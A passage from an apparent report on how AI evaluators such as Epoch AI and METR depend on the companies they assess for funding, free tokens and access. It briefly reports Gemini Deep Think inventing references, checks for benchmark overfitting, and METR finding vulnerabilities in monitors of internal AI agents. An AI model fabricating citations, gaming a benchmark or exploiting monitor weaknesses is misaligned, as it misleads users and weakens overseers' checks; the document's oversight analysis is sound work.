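That prediction proved wrong in April 2025, when Epoch published its own result for o3 of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). There are several innocent explanations for the gap. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had got over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model had much more computing power to spend on each question (Candid.Technology, *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*). Epoch also suggested that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, or that the difference may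 have come from the problems themselves (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290. The released model was also not the version that OpenAI had tested in December.

OpenAI ran the first test itself and Epoch published the lower number, so the gap, whatever its cause, is not evidence that Epoch changed a score to please its customer.

#### Did access to the solutions raise OpenAI's scores?

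Epoch has since compared OpenAI's models on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and problems whose solutions it lacks. If the models had learned the solutions, they should do better on the first group. The results below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 is a later set of 50 research-level problems, 48 of which Epoch kept private.

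| Model | Problem set | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI did not have, and Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed "no evidence of over-fitting". An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the holdout (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*). The Tier 4 results are more convincing because OpenAI has neither the text of the 20 held-out problems nor their solutions, so Romer's objection doesn't apply.

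The result for Tiers 1–3 is less reassuring. GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions than on the 53 held-out problems, whose text OpenAI can read. Epoch found that the difference was not statistically significant, but with only 53 problems in the holdout, the gap would have to reach roughly 15 points to be significant at the 5% level, so the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage. The two sets may also differ in difficulty. Running rival companies' models on both would help show whether they do, since those companies don't have the solutions to either set.

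The case therefore established two faults, late disclosure and unequal access. OpenAI could practise on a test that its rivals could not see, which gave it an advantage even if it didn't train on the answers. Nobody has shown that it trained on them or that Epoch altered a score. The later comparisons used different models, so they can't settle the question for o3.

#### What Epoch changed

Epoch admitted it had not communicated clearly enough. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Its FrontierMath results pages now carry a notice of OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Epoch also withheld more of Tier 4 from OpenAI than it had of the original set. But it kept the central term of the deal, so OpenAI still has problems and solutions that other developers can't see.

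In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work with OpenAI, which is presumably connected to these corrections. When a company helps pay for corrections to a test its own models take, outsiders should check whether the corrections favoured those models. In this case, scores rose generally and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar (Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*), which suggests that the corrections did not favour OpenAI's models.

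OpenAI's special access matters less now, because models solve most of the benchmark's problems, including a model from Anthropic, which didn't have that access. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), written by a mathematician who contributed to Tier 4, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached about 90% by the summer of 2026 and that OpenAI's newest models scored slightly higher.

### Epoch's other contracts with AI companies

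Epoch AI continued to work for AI companies after the FrontierMath affair. It lists the projects below, without amounts. The last column adds what Epoch has published elsewhere about the terms.

| Company | Period | Work | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024/25 | FrontierMath benchmark | OpenAI owns the problems and has exclusive access to most solutions |
| OpenAI | 2026 | Verifiers for FrontierMath: Open Problems | Epoch owns the benchmark; anyone may buy access |
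| OpenAI | 2026 | FrontierMath data audit | None found |
| Google DeepMind | 2024/25 | Joint report | None found |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Model evaluations | Epoch kept editorial control of its Deep Think report |
| Google DeepMind | 2026 | Test of its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath | None found |
| xAI | 2025 | Model evaluations | Epoch kept editorial control and signed no confidentiality agreement |
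| Anthropic | 2024 | Small pilot for a new benchmark | None found |

The two reports with published terms contain real criticism. xAI paid for Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which praised the model's skill at long calculations but called some of xAI's performance charts misleading. For two competitions meant for pen and paper, xAI had reported scores from a version of the model that could run code. It had also graded the model's answers in a third competition itself, without much transparency. Epoch separately published a score of 2% for Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4.

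Google paid for Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Deep Think set records on FrontierMath, but Epoch reported that the model invented references or cited papers for results they did not contain. It also failed all ten attempts at each of two older Olympiad problems.

These reports show that a paid evaluator can criticise its customer in public, but not whether Epoch would have been harsher on a company that hadn't paid. Epoch also had to work with what the customer gave it. For example, xAI sent its own top-rated solutions to three Olympiad-style problems, so Epoch saw the model's best work. Epoch found a mistake in one solution and would have marked another down. Both reports invited other developers to hire Epoch for similar work, and a frank report may attract customers who want a credible assessment and put off those who don't.

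Before accepting a project, Epoch asks, among other questions, whether the work will become public and whether Epoch will have full editorial independence over "publishable outputs". The question about independence doesn't cover work that stays private, such as some advice to governments. Outsiders find private consulting harder to judge because they can't compare the advice with what the evaluator says in public.

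Epoch's customer list also includes organisations other than AI companies. Epoch has consulted for Bridgewater's AIA Labs and the British government, and researched AI trends for Sequoia Capital Global Equities. An investment firm may own shares in an assessed firm, so its contracts should be checked too. METR is also on the list, because it worked with Epoch on a software engineering benchmark in 2025. Readers who treat the two evaluators' findings as independent of each other should know about that link.

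Epoch may leave out projects worth less than $30,000. A reader therefore can't assume that a company missing from the list has paid nothing.

### Licences for tests

An evaluator can also build a test with its own money and sell access to it. Epoch AI did this with a newer benchmark of problems that mathematicians have not yet solved. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, anyone may buy access to the verifiers, and the proceeds help pay the mathematicians who create them. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer.

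This arrangement is better than the first FrontierMath contract. Epoch owns the benchmark, so OpenAI can't stop a rival from buying the same access. The problems had no known solutions when Epoch chose them, so OpenAI could not have received an answer key. OpenAI could train a model by using a verifier to reward correct solutions, but a model that succeeded would still have solved an open problem.

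Epoch's licence income is vulnerable because all of it came from OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped buying, Epoch would have to find another customer or cover the cost from donations. A seller would face much less pressure if it sold a licence to ten developers at a published price than to one at a private price, even if the total income were the same.

### Audit criteria and training

Some organisations write the criteria that auditors apply, or train the auditors. ForHumanity, a nonprofit, does both for audits of AI systems. The assessed firm may never pay such an organisation directly. The organisation's usual customers are auditors and people who want a qualification, and each provides only a small part of its income.

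The market can still create pressure without anyone making a threat. Auditors would rather license criteria that their clients can meet, so few may license a very strict standard. Similarly, a training course that fails half its students will probably attract fewer applicants. AI companies can also become large customers if they send staff on the courses or license the criteria for internal reviews.

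A reader can check this income by finding out who buys in bulk and whether those buyers help write the criteria. For a training programme, the pass rate is useful to know, and so is whether the people who mark the exam also have to sell the course. It also helps to know whether the organisation can withdraw a certificate from an auditor who does poor work, and whether it has ever done so.

### Membership dues and partnerships

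MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes AILuminate, a benchmark that grades how AI systems respond to hazardous requests. Its members include developers, such as Google and Microsoft, whose models it tests. Dues from many members pose less risk to an evaluator's independence than a contract with one company, because losing one member need not ruin the evaluator. Rival members also have a reason to object if a test favours one of them.

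Member companies that compete with each other can still share an interest in an easy test. If a strict passing grade would embarrass every large member, competition between them won't produce one. It therefore matters who sets the grades, whether members can see or delay results before publication, how much of the budget comes from companies whose models are being tested, and whether outsiders with no product to sell have enough votes to block a weak standard.

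Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, publishes risk ratings of AI products. In January 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to produce guidance on AI for parents, teachers and young people. The partnership could influence its ratings even though it isn't a fee for them, because a very bad rating for ChatGPT could embarrass both partners. OpenAI also benefits from the association with a trusted name, whatever the rating. A reader should list the partnership among the organisation's ties, record any money separately, and check whether the staff who rate products also manage relations with OpenAI.

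### Questions to ask of any contract

1. **Who owns the output?** The owner of a test usually decides who can see it, and that can matter more than the size of the fee. OpenAI's ownership of the FrontierMath problems kept them from its rivals, while Epoch can sell the verifiers to all comers. The contract should also settle whether the customer can see the questions or answers before it takes the test.

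2. **Who may publish, and what?** Epoch was free to publish FrontierMath scores from the start, but it couldn't disclose who had paid for the benchmark. A promise of editorial independence is therefore incomplete unless it covers the customer's identity and the main terms. Look for the company's right to review drafts, the grounds on which it can demand cuts, and any time limit on its review.

3. **What share of income does it provide?** Add up everything the firm paid in a year, including fees from other departments and an estimate for free computing, and divide by the evaluator's total income for the same year. An evaluator that can't reveal an exact fee may still be able to say whether the firm provides more or less than, say, 5% of its income.

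4. **Can the firm refuse to renew?** If it can do so without giving a reason, a fixed fee offers only limited protection. Check the end date as well as the renewal clause. A contract that expires a month after the report is due gives the firm more leverage than one with two years left to run.

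## Checking dependence on free model use and company access

METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Companies measure and charge for model use in tokens, which are small pieces of text, usually a word or part of one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR tokens and access.

Access dependence is an evaluator's need for models and information that the assessed firm may withhold. If a company stopped supplying free tokens, METR could buy them, but unreleased models, confidential safety reports and interviews with the people who trained the models aren't for sale. This dependence doesn't appear in the evaluator's accounts, so a reader has to look for it separately.

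### Putting a price on free tokens

AI companies publish their prices per million tokens, and usually charge more for the text a model generates than for the text it is given. Readers can value free use by multiplying the number of tokens by the list price, and can count the result as income from the company.

Suppose a hypothetical evaluator receives $7.2 million in cash in a year and uses one company's models for free. That year, it sends the models 100 billion tokens and gets back 12 billion. Other customers pay $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million returned.

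| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sent | 100,000 million × $5 per million | $500,000 |
| Tokens returned | 12,000 million × $25 per million | $300,000 |
| Free use from the company | $500,000 + $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Total income | $7,200,000 + $800,000 | $8,000,000 |
| Company's share of income | $800,000 ÷ $8,000,000 | 10% |

An evaluator could truthfully tell its readers "we take no money from this company" even if the company had supplied a tenth of its resources through free model use.

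List price can overstate the value of free model use. A customer this large might negotiate a 40% discount, which would cut the value to $480,000 and the share to about 6%. The evaluator might also run fewer tests if it had to pay for them. But anyone can look up the list price, and using it treats every evaluator alike. An evaluator that thinks the figure is too high can publish a lower estimate beside it and explain the difference. The company's own cost of running the model is probably lower still, but it doesn't measure what the evaluator would lose without free use.

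Evaluators can usually get the token counts from their accounts with each company, so the calculation takes little work. They should calculate a separate figure for each company, since a single total of free tokens would hide heavy reliance on one of them.

METR gives no dollar value for its free tokens on the page where it acknowledges them, but a rough calculation suggests that they matter less to it than they once did. METR's *Updates* page records that by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. If METR spent that evenly over three years, it would have about $24 million a year, and free tokens would have to be worth about $2.6 million a year to make up 10% of its income. METR could therefore probably afford to pay for much of its model use. A small evaluator could not, since the $800,000 of tokens in the example would be 44% of the income of an organisation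 that also received $1 million in cash.

The list can include computing, laptops and desks at their rental cost. Six desks at $1,000 each a month for three months come to $18,000, which is trivial for an organisation of METR's size. However, if the evaluator can read certain documents only in the company's office or on company laptops, losing the desk or laptop also means losing access to those documents.

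### Access that nobody sells

An unreleased model has no list price. The price of the released version is a poor substitute because it doesn't capture the value of early access, which lets the evaluator find problems before the public is exposed to them. METR (2026) dated its observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23, 2026, and published them on November 9. The price of a similar public model could give a minimum value for the computing METR used, but not for the early access.

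An invented price for such access would make the income list look more exact than it is. It is better to list the access without an amount and record what the evaluator received, between which dates, and who could end it.

| Support | What to record | If the company withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on sale | Tokens at list price | The evaluator can buy them |
| Computing | Rental price of the same machines | The evaluator can rent elsewhere |
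| Desks and laptops | Local rental price | The evaluator can work elsewhere, but may lose documents kept on site |
| Unreleased models | Version and dates, no amount | No substitute before release |
| Internal documents and interviews | What the evaluator saw, no amount | No substitute |

Another way to gauge access dependence is to count how much of an evaluator's published work needed a company's cooperation. METR lists 14 updates between February 17 and November 5, 2026. Eight assess a particular company's models, risk reports or internal monitoring, and the rest cover subjects such as fundraising and security. Of those eight, six concern Anthropic and two concern OpenAI. METR published two more assessments of Anthropic in November, which bring Anthropic's share to eight out of ten. The list leaves out METR's research papers and its Frontier Risk Report, which covered several companies,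 so this is not a share of all its work. Still, if Anthropic ended the relationship, METR would lose most of its assessments of particular companies, while its cash income would stay the same.

### How METR says access has shaped its work

Companies supplied METR with internal models in early 2026 for the Frontier Risk Report. METR said in the report that its need for good relations with those companies had shaped the process.

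Companies could leave the exercise silently, so readers know which companies stayed to the end but not whether another left after seeing where the work was heading. A company that can leave without publicity also has more bargaining power over everything else, including the wording.

METR also set a high threshold for contesting redactions, the cuts that companies made to protect confidential information. This avoids arguments over trivial details, but several cuts that are each too minor to contest could together remove something important.

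The most serious admission is that METR dropped some claims that were unflattering to companies. It judged those claims weak and marginal, and any careful editor removes weak claims. The cuts would be a problem if METR was less strict with weak claims that made a company look good. A report that dropped only the unflattering ones would favor the company, even if every remaining sentence were defensible.

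METR had little to gain by volunteering any of this, which makes the statements credible. They are good evidence that the companies' wishes affected the process, but they don't establish that METR's main conclusions would have differed without that pressure.

Access also restricts what an evaluator's staff can say in conversation. METR has six levels of confidentiality, gives unreleased models codenames such as "playful-panda", and trains new staff with mock questioning. In its policy, METR tells staff, "Don't comment on labs based on non-public info." They can make specific points that public information supports, but METR asks them to avoid sweeping comparisons outside official statements. It also warns that confirming METR does *not* have access to something can reveal information by exclusion. These precautions are sensible for anyone trusted with trade secrets, but they also mean that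 a journalist who asks whether a company has refused METR access may get no answer.

Evaluators also depend on company employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" over sensitive information and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

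### METR's team inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also provides hardware and a place to work. It cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

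By then, METR had been working at Anthropic for two months on a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR for the study but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

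METR published the results on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions.

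The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better models from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny explains that these had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only the public evidence could therefore think that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

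#### What each side says about the redactions

Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It had already argued in October that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because malicious actors could use some of it and other parts, such as details of computing and training, are commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let outside evaluators see the private information and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

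METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a rival would want to know how it is making faster progress. But the same information would help outsiders challenge Anthropic's account of its own risks, and nobody can weigh these two considerations without seeing what it removed. The loss is greater because much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous. METR says the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have reached a different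 figure from the same material.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had raised a similar worry six weeks earlier in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. The science of how people might lose control of AI is young, with no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine its overseers, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. An accountant can keep a client's ledgers private because readers know which rules the accountant applied. AI evaluators don't have standard rules yet, so their verdicts are worth much less to readers without the evidence behind them.

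#### Rights on paper and in use

Anthropic has had different rights over different pieces of METR's work. The table covers four that METR published within three weeks: the acceleration study; *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026); *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026); and the evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2.

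| Work, with 2026 date | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication; redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Acceleration study, November 5 | Interviews and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Majority of the most informative evidence removed |
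| Automated R&D review, November 5 | Private risk report and other internal data | Redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 evaluation, November 9 | The model through an API, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |

Anthropic had a veto over the misalignment review, the strongest right it held, but cut nothing. It cut most of the key evidence from the acceleration study, where its right was narrower. The most likely reason is that the acceleration study examined how Anthropic builds its models, while the misalignment review was fairly light and based on one document. Comparing only the contract terms would have suggested the opposite result, so it is worth checking how a company has used its rights as well as what they are.

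The misalignment review also shows how an evaluator can disclose changes other than redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's feedback led to small wording changes, clarifications and an improvement to their methodology, but did not alter any conclusion. For the Mythos evaluation, METR discloses that Anthropic could edit the summary METR drafted for the system card. Readers would need to see the first draft to tell whether any edits softened it.

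The acceleration study also produced two smaller signs of pressure. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. This shows that the company could narrow an assessment already under way. It is not evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, because METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject. One member of the METR team had also been discussing a job at Anthropic. That person received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

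### Can an evaluator be a check if the company can end its access?

Gyges argued in September 2026, before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, that METR could not be a real check on the company while Anthropic could revoke its access. A check is most needed when the company doesn't want one, but an evaluator that works by consent may lose its access when the news turns bad. It may also hold back to keep that access. METR accepts at least part of this argument. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted in the acceleration study that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

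METR's defenders can point to its published assessments of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of a model automating AI research. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and said it would publish another update if the final changes materially affected its opinion. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

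METR's access also let it catch a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which outsiders could not have seen. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The numerical difference is tiny, but Anthropic gave readers of the public version a firmer assurance than it gave in private.

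METR has also published practical failings it found at the companies. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR and an employee of the nonprofit Redwood Research also found vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at OpenAI.

This record is decent evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on, and that Anthropic will tolerate the criticism, at least to a point. Five months after the critical review in May, Anthropic gave METR more access. But in November METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk had been low. A finding that a valuable new model was too dangerous to release would test the relationship much more.

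The published criticism also doesn't fully answer Gyges. It shows that METR can be frank about what it has seen, but Gyges questions whether METR can insist on seeing what it needs. The dropped computing check supports Gyges on that point. Disclosure has improved, however. Companies could leave the Frontier Risk Report without the public being told, whereas in November METR was able to tell readers that Anthropic had dropped the check and that it had removed most of the best evidence.

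## Tracing donations back to owners and employees of AI firms

Money from an AI company's shares can pay an evaluator's salaries even if the company itself gives the evaluator nothing. For example, an early investor might donate shares to a foundation, which gives money to a grantmaker, which funds the evaluator. The evaluator's accounts show only the last gift, so a reader has to trace the money back one donor at a time.

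| Step | What to find out | Where to look | Where the trail often ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Who gave, and how much | Funding page, tax return | A donor-advised fund or an anonymous donor |
| Grantmaker | Whose money it passed on | Grants database, annual letter | A pooled fund that doesn't name its contributors |
| Grantmaker's donor | Where the wealth came from, and whether the donor works at the firm | Tax returns, established news | A private individual |
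| Donor's assets | What fraction is in the assessed firm | Foundation tax returns, securities filings | An investment fund that holds the shares |

Recording who decides at each step also helps, because the person who owns the shares may have no say over the grants.

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, are the easiest donors to check in the United States. They must publicly name their large contributors and list their investments on Form 990-PF. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 is an example.

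Individuals publish nothing comparable, but Anthropic's stock market listing should make tracing slightly easier. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Institutions that manage at least $100 million of US-listed shares must report their holdings every quarter. The first reports likely to include Anthropic are due in February 2027, although an investment manager may combine several clients' shares in one report.

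### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving provides nearly all of Epoch AI's donations and provided most of the money that FAR.AI raised in 2025. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient also gave $36 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

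The couple's foundation is Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, that instead of hiring their own foundation staff, they had helped create the grantmaker that became Coefficient, whose research other donors could also use. The tax returns compiled by Siviq list Tuna as president of both Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving Advisors in 2024.

Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna now matter more than they used to. They provided over $200 million of the funding that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna had given more than $600 million by November of that year. If most of that went through Coefficient, the couple supplied roughly three-quarters of the money it directed.

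#### Where are the Anthropic shares?

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and had a non-voting seat on its board. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

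Good Ventures is an obvious possible recipient of the shares, but the figures in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* stop at June 2024, before the transfer. The next return, for the year to June 2025, was due by May 2026 even with an extension. If Good Ventures received the shares, that return should list the gift and the donors, but another kind of nonprofit may not list individual shareholdings in its return.

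Bass (2026) claimed in a September post on X that Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, the majority of its portfolio, and that the same stock had been worth $500 million early in 2025. The *Times* article supports the claim that a nonprofit has a very valuable stake, but not that the nonprofit is Good Ventures. The $7.7 billion figure is also very close to the foundation's entire net assets in June 2024, $7.76 billion. That may be a coincidence, but it is worth ruling out a mix-up before repeating the figure.

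*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. It also reports that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The newsletter reports no evidence that his job has directly influenced Coefficient's grants.

The newsletter is useful for finding things to check, but some of its figures are wrong. It gives $336 million both as Coefficient's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011. Smith puts the all-causes total at $7 billion. The newsletter also says a $37.8 billion pledge is about seven times $336 million, when it is more than 110 times as much. Its claims about Karnofsky may well be right, but they need a better source.

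### Calculating the look-through share

The look-through share is the part of an evaluator's income that depends on the assessed firm once each funder's own holdings are counted. To calculate it, multiply each source's share of the evaluator's income by the fraction of that source tied to the firm, then add the results:

Look-through share = (share₁ × fraction₁) + (share₂ × fraction₂) + …

The fraction is 100% for cash or free goods from the firm itself. For a foundation, it is the proportion of its assets held in the firm's stock. Gifts from current employees are harder to classify because an employee may have other wealth, but counting them at 100% is a reasonable convention, since employees' pay and usually some of their savings depend on the firm.

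Here is an invented evaluator:

| Source | Share of income | Fraction tied to the firm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tokens from the firm | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Foundation with 40% of its assets in the firm's stock | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Unrelated donors | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **30%** |

If the firm's share price halves, the foundation loses 20% of its assets. If the foundation then cuts its grants in proportion, the evaluator's grant falls from 50% to 40% of the evaluator's old income. The evaluator loses 10% of its income, assuming the firm still supplies the tokens.

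In practice, grants don't follow assets so closely. According to ProPublica, Good Ventures' assets fell by about 9% in the year to June 2022, while its charitable payments doubled to $344 million. Two years later, its assets grew by 35% and its payments by only 12%. A foundation can draw on its reserves after a bad year, so a fall in the share price may take years to affect an evaluator's funding, if it ever does.

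#### Exposure is not influence

The two tied sources in the example would put different kinds of pressure on the evaluator. The firm could stop the free tokens over a report it disliked, but it couldn't stop the foundation's grant, and the foundation's staff might not know or care how a report would affect the share price. The formula still gives the foundation twice the weight of the tokens, because it measures how much money depends on the firm's fortunes and does not account for who can use that money as a threat.

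The formula can also miss influence. Suppose an AI company's chief executive sells all of their shares, puts the cash into a foundation and uses it to fund an evaluator of the company. The foundation's assets have no link to the company, but the person who decides whether to renew the evaluator's grant still runs it. Anyone who publishes the look-through share should therefore also note who controls each source.

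#### Trying it on Epoch AI

About 96% of Epoch's donations by value came from Coefficient. If three-quarters of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, they account for roughly 72% of Epoch's donations. The share that traces back to Anthropic then depends on what fraction of the couple's charitable money is in Anthropic stock, which outsiders cannot confirm. The table uses Bass's two figures as assumptions and adds them to the $7.94 billion that Good Ventures held in June 2024.

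| Assumption | Anthropic's share of Good Ventures' assets | Look-through share of Epoch's donations |
|---|---|---|
| Another nonprofit has the shares and doesn't fund Coefficient's grants | 0% | 0% |
| Good Ventures has $500 million of shares | 6% | 4% |
| Good Ventures has $7.7 billion of shares | 49% | 35% |

The range is too wide to support any firm statement about Epoch, so the missing tax return matters. The table also treats Coefficient's other donors as unconnected to Anthropic. If all of them had made their money from Anthropic, which is very unlikely, the last figure would rise to about 59%.

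The same calculation should be repeated for each assessed firm. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which also develops AI models. Meta shares could easily account for more of the couple's giving than Anthropic shares, although critics have said much less about the Meta shares.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and is an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund only recommends grants, so a reader who sees its name on an evaluator's website still has to find out who paid for that particular grant.

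Tallinn doesn't have to publish his assets, so the fraction in Anthropic stock is unknown. In some cases, such as Epoch's, this makes little difference. Tallinn and the fund together account for about 2.5% of Epoch's stated donations, so they could add at most about 2.5 percentage points to its look-through share, even if all his assets were Anthropic shares.

The gap is much more serious for SaferAI, which rates Anthropic along with other companies. Tallinn is its primary funder, according to the newsletter, but no amount is given, so SaferAI's look-through share could be anything from a few per cent to most of its income. An Anthropic researcher on SaferAI's advisory board gives input on its ratings methodology, according to the same newsletter. SaferAI could answer most of these questions by publishing Tallinn's share of its income and describing what that researcher does.

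### Wealth from Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their equity. In *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) valued the pledges at $79.4 billion in October 2026, using the latest private share price. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) valued them at $112 billion, using the price of the public offering a month later. A thousandth of that would be $112 million, well above the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months of 2026.

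Pledged donations don't belong in an evaluator's income list until they arrive. Sataua reports that Anthropic told investors the pledges were voluntary and revocable, and that their timing and recipients were uncertain. The founders may also give through donor-advised funds, which would make the money harder to trace.

Giving away their shares won't end the founders' control of Anthropic, either. Together they hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a jointly owned company. A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how that company votes. However, a separate trust can appoint most of Anthropic's board. If a founder's foundation funds an evaluator, the founder will probably still be helping to run the firm being assessed.

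Gifts from ordinary employees are already reaching evaluators. If current employees' gifts are counted at 100%, Transluce's look-through share for 2025 was at least 32% for Anthropic and 6% for OpenAI. Both figures could be higher, since Transluce doesn't identify its other donors. The gifts could soon be much larger, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, Pollard reports. Evaluators' accounts for 2027 will therefore be the first to show the full effect of the listing.

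Some of this wealth will probably pass through Coefficient. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new giving. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejected the suggestion that it was becoming an arm of the company: "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said he had basically no idea how much would come from Anthropic's donors, who were individuals making their own choices. That is a fair answer for now, but a grantmaker that hopes to attract those individuals has some reason not to upset them, even before they give anything.

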